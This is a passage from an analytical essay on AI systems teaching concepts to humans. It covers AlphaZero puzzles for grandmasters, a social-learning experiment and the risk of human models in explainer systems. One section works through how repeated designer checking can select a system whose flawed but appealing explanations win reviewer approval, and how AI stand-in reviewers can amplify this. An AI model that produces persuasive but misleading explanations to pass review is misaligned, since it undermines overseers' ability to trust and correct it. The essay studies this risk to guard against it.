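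Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on a concept's positions. However, the students trained on a concept's positions also did better on random positions, so some of their improvement may have come from more instructive examples and not from the particular concept.

The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 percent, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. But the filter compares concepts with human games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in them.

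### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

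| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to attack a knight. Black drove it away by advancing a pawn, and the bishop retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which exposes Black's king and lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

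The researchers describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't clear what the concept's examples have in common. The player who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. So the concept was partly learnable even though nobody could say exactly what it was. A player could use it in play but could explain it to a colleague only by showing more puzzles.

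The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the teaching had no effect, scores that changed would be equally likely to rise or fall, and at least 8 of 10 would rise about 5 percent of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far luck could have moved the average, and this one looks too small. Gains come in whole puzzles, and no combination of 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls with that average has a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by the reported figure.

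The paper describes no control group of players. The grandmasters may have learned from AlphaZero's lines just to look for strange moves, which would have helped with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think such strong players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for surprising ideas. The researchers could have tested this by showing some players AlphaZero's lines from random positions, as they did with the machine students. Each player also studied a different set of concepts, so a poor result could reflect either a difficult concept or a player having a bad day.

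### A larger experiment with a comparison group

Brinkmann and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a far simpler problem. They paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing 10 moves through a network of links, where each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because those moves led to the links worth 400. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy.

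The participants formed 30 populations of five generations each. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Everyone in later generations saw the previous generation's scores, chose one of its players, and copied that player's moves on a network before trying new ones. In the populations without machines, 1 of 600 people discovered the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations with machines, people in every later generation used the strategy. In the other 6, it appeared but later died out.

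The comparison shows that a strategy can be very hard for people to discover but fairly easy for them to learn. Nobody explained the strategy to players in words, yet about 30 to 50 percent of them in each later generation of the populations with machines described it when the researchers asked how they had played. These were ordinary participants who learned in a single session, whereas chess players needed years of training before they could attempt AlphaZero's puzzles.

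However, the strategy fits in one sentence, which makes it a much easier test than a latent that combines hundreds of measurements. Learners could also see which players scored highest, and in the generation that followed the machines, 90 percent chose to copy a machine. People would pay the same attention to a restricted system only if it produced results they could verify. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a system whose discoveries have not so far given people new intuitions, although scientists use its predictions.

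### Human knowledge outside the system

AlphaZero had no model of the grandmasters, but the people who extracted its concepts knew a lot about chess players. They used human games to decide which concepts were new. They chose puzzles as the teaching method because coaches already teach that way, and world champions as the students because only players at that level seemed likely to learn from so few examples. According to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, they also used concepts that people had labeled and starting positions from an encyclopedia of openings, and they checked the puzzles by hand to remove trivial ones.

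None of this knowledge reached AlphaZero, whose training was already over. This is the best reply to the argument that an explainer must model its listener. Someone has to know something about the readers, but that someone can be the designers. A thermometer works the same way. Its maker knew which scale people use and how large to make the numbers, but nothing in the thermometer predicts what its users will believe, so it can't adjust a reading to please them.

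Part of the designers' work may not require people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods that rely on human feedback could still work if a purely algorithmic system supplied the feedback instead. The chess study, for example, used a machine student instead of a person to test whether concepts were teachable. The machine student was only a partial substitute. The preprint warns that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people, and the grandmasters improved on only 8 of the 13 concepts that had passed the test.

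For a steel system, designers could check once that metallurgists share a concept. They would take a latent the system uses, have metallurgists study samples with high and low values of it, and see whether the metallurgists could sort new samples correctly. If so, the designers would name the latent in the conversion table and freeze both the table and the network. Human models are dangerous in an independent audit because they contain information about what people find convincing. The table has no such information, though a strict critic might still call it a human model because it records which words people use.

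### When checking becomes selection

The designers' knowledge can leak into the system if they repeatedly check and change it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers, but it can still be strong after enough rounds.

Suppose the designers have 100 versions of a system. Ninety-nine give sound explanations, which reviewers accept 60 percent of the time, and one gives flawed but appealing explanations, which they accept 90 percent of the time. After each round, the designers copy the versions in proportion to how often reviewers accepted their explanations. The flawed version's share rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent after one round, 57 percent after 12, and 97 percent after 20. Although no version received any data about people, the designers have selected the one whose flawed explanations reviewers tend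 to accept.

Familiar concepts don't prevent people from trusting an output too much, because people may trust it more when they recognize its concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied people who worked with an AI system that displayed the concepts behind its predictions. Seeing the concepts helped. Letting people correct the concepts as well brought their decisions closer to the machine's, which designers selecting for agreement would have counted as a success, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy and could make them trust the machine too much.

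Replacing the reviewers with a machine could make the problem worse. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested whether AI models could stand in for people when researchers compare explanations. In an earlier experiment, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels from three kinds of explanation, with accuracies of 59.0, 61.4 and 63.6 percent. Eight of the 14 AI models ranked the three kinds in the same order, which a random guesser would do one time in six. A stand-in like this would keep the human model outside the restricted system, but it could also score a million explanations overnight, and choosing the best of a million can pass on up to 20 bits of information about what readers like. Designers could more safely use a stand-in to look for confusing passages in a finished output than to choose between outputs.

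One precaution is to limit the number of rounds and keep some reviewers back until the end. These new reviewers would probably reject an explanation that exploits a mistake peculiar to the first reviewers, but they would still accept one that exploits a mistake nearly everyone makes.

A better remedy is to select outputs by their results instead of by reviewers' approval. If designers reject a furnace schedule because the bar cracked, the rejection carries information about steel and almost none about the reviewers. Explanations can be tested similarly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes judging an explanation by whether scientists can use it to solve problems or make predictions that they couldn't before. Metallurgists would read the system's explanation, predict the toughness of new bars, and compare their predictions with laboratory measurements. A control group would make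 predictions without the explanation.

Repeated selection on this test would still reveal something about how metallurgists learn, but an appealing explanation that led them to wrong predictions would score poorly. The test would have to include bars made from the system's recommended recipes. Otherwise, an explanation could improve its readers' predictions about ordinary steels but mislead them about the steel they were going to build with.
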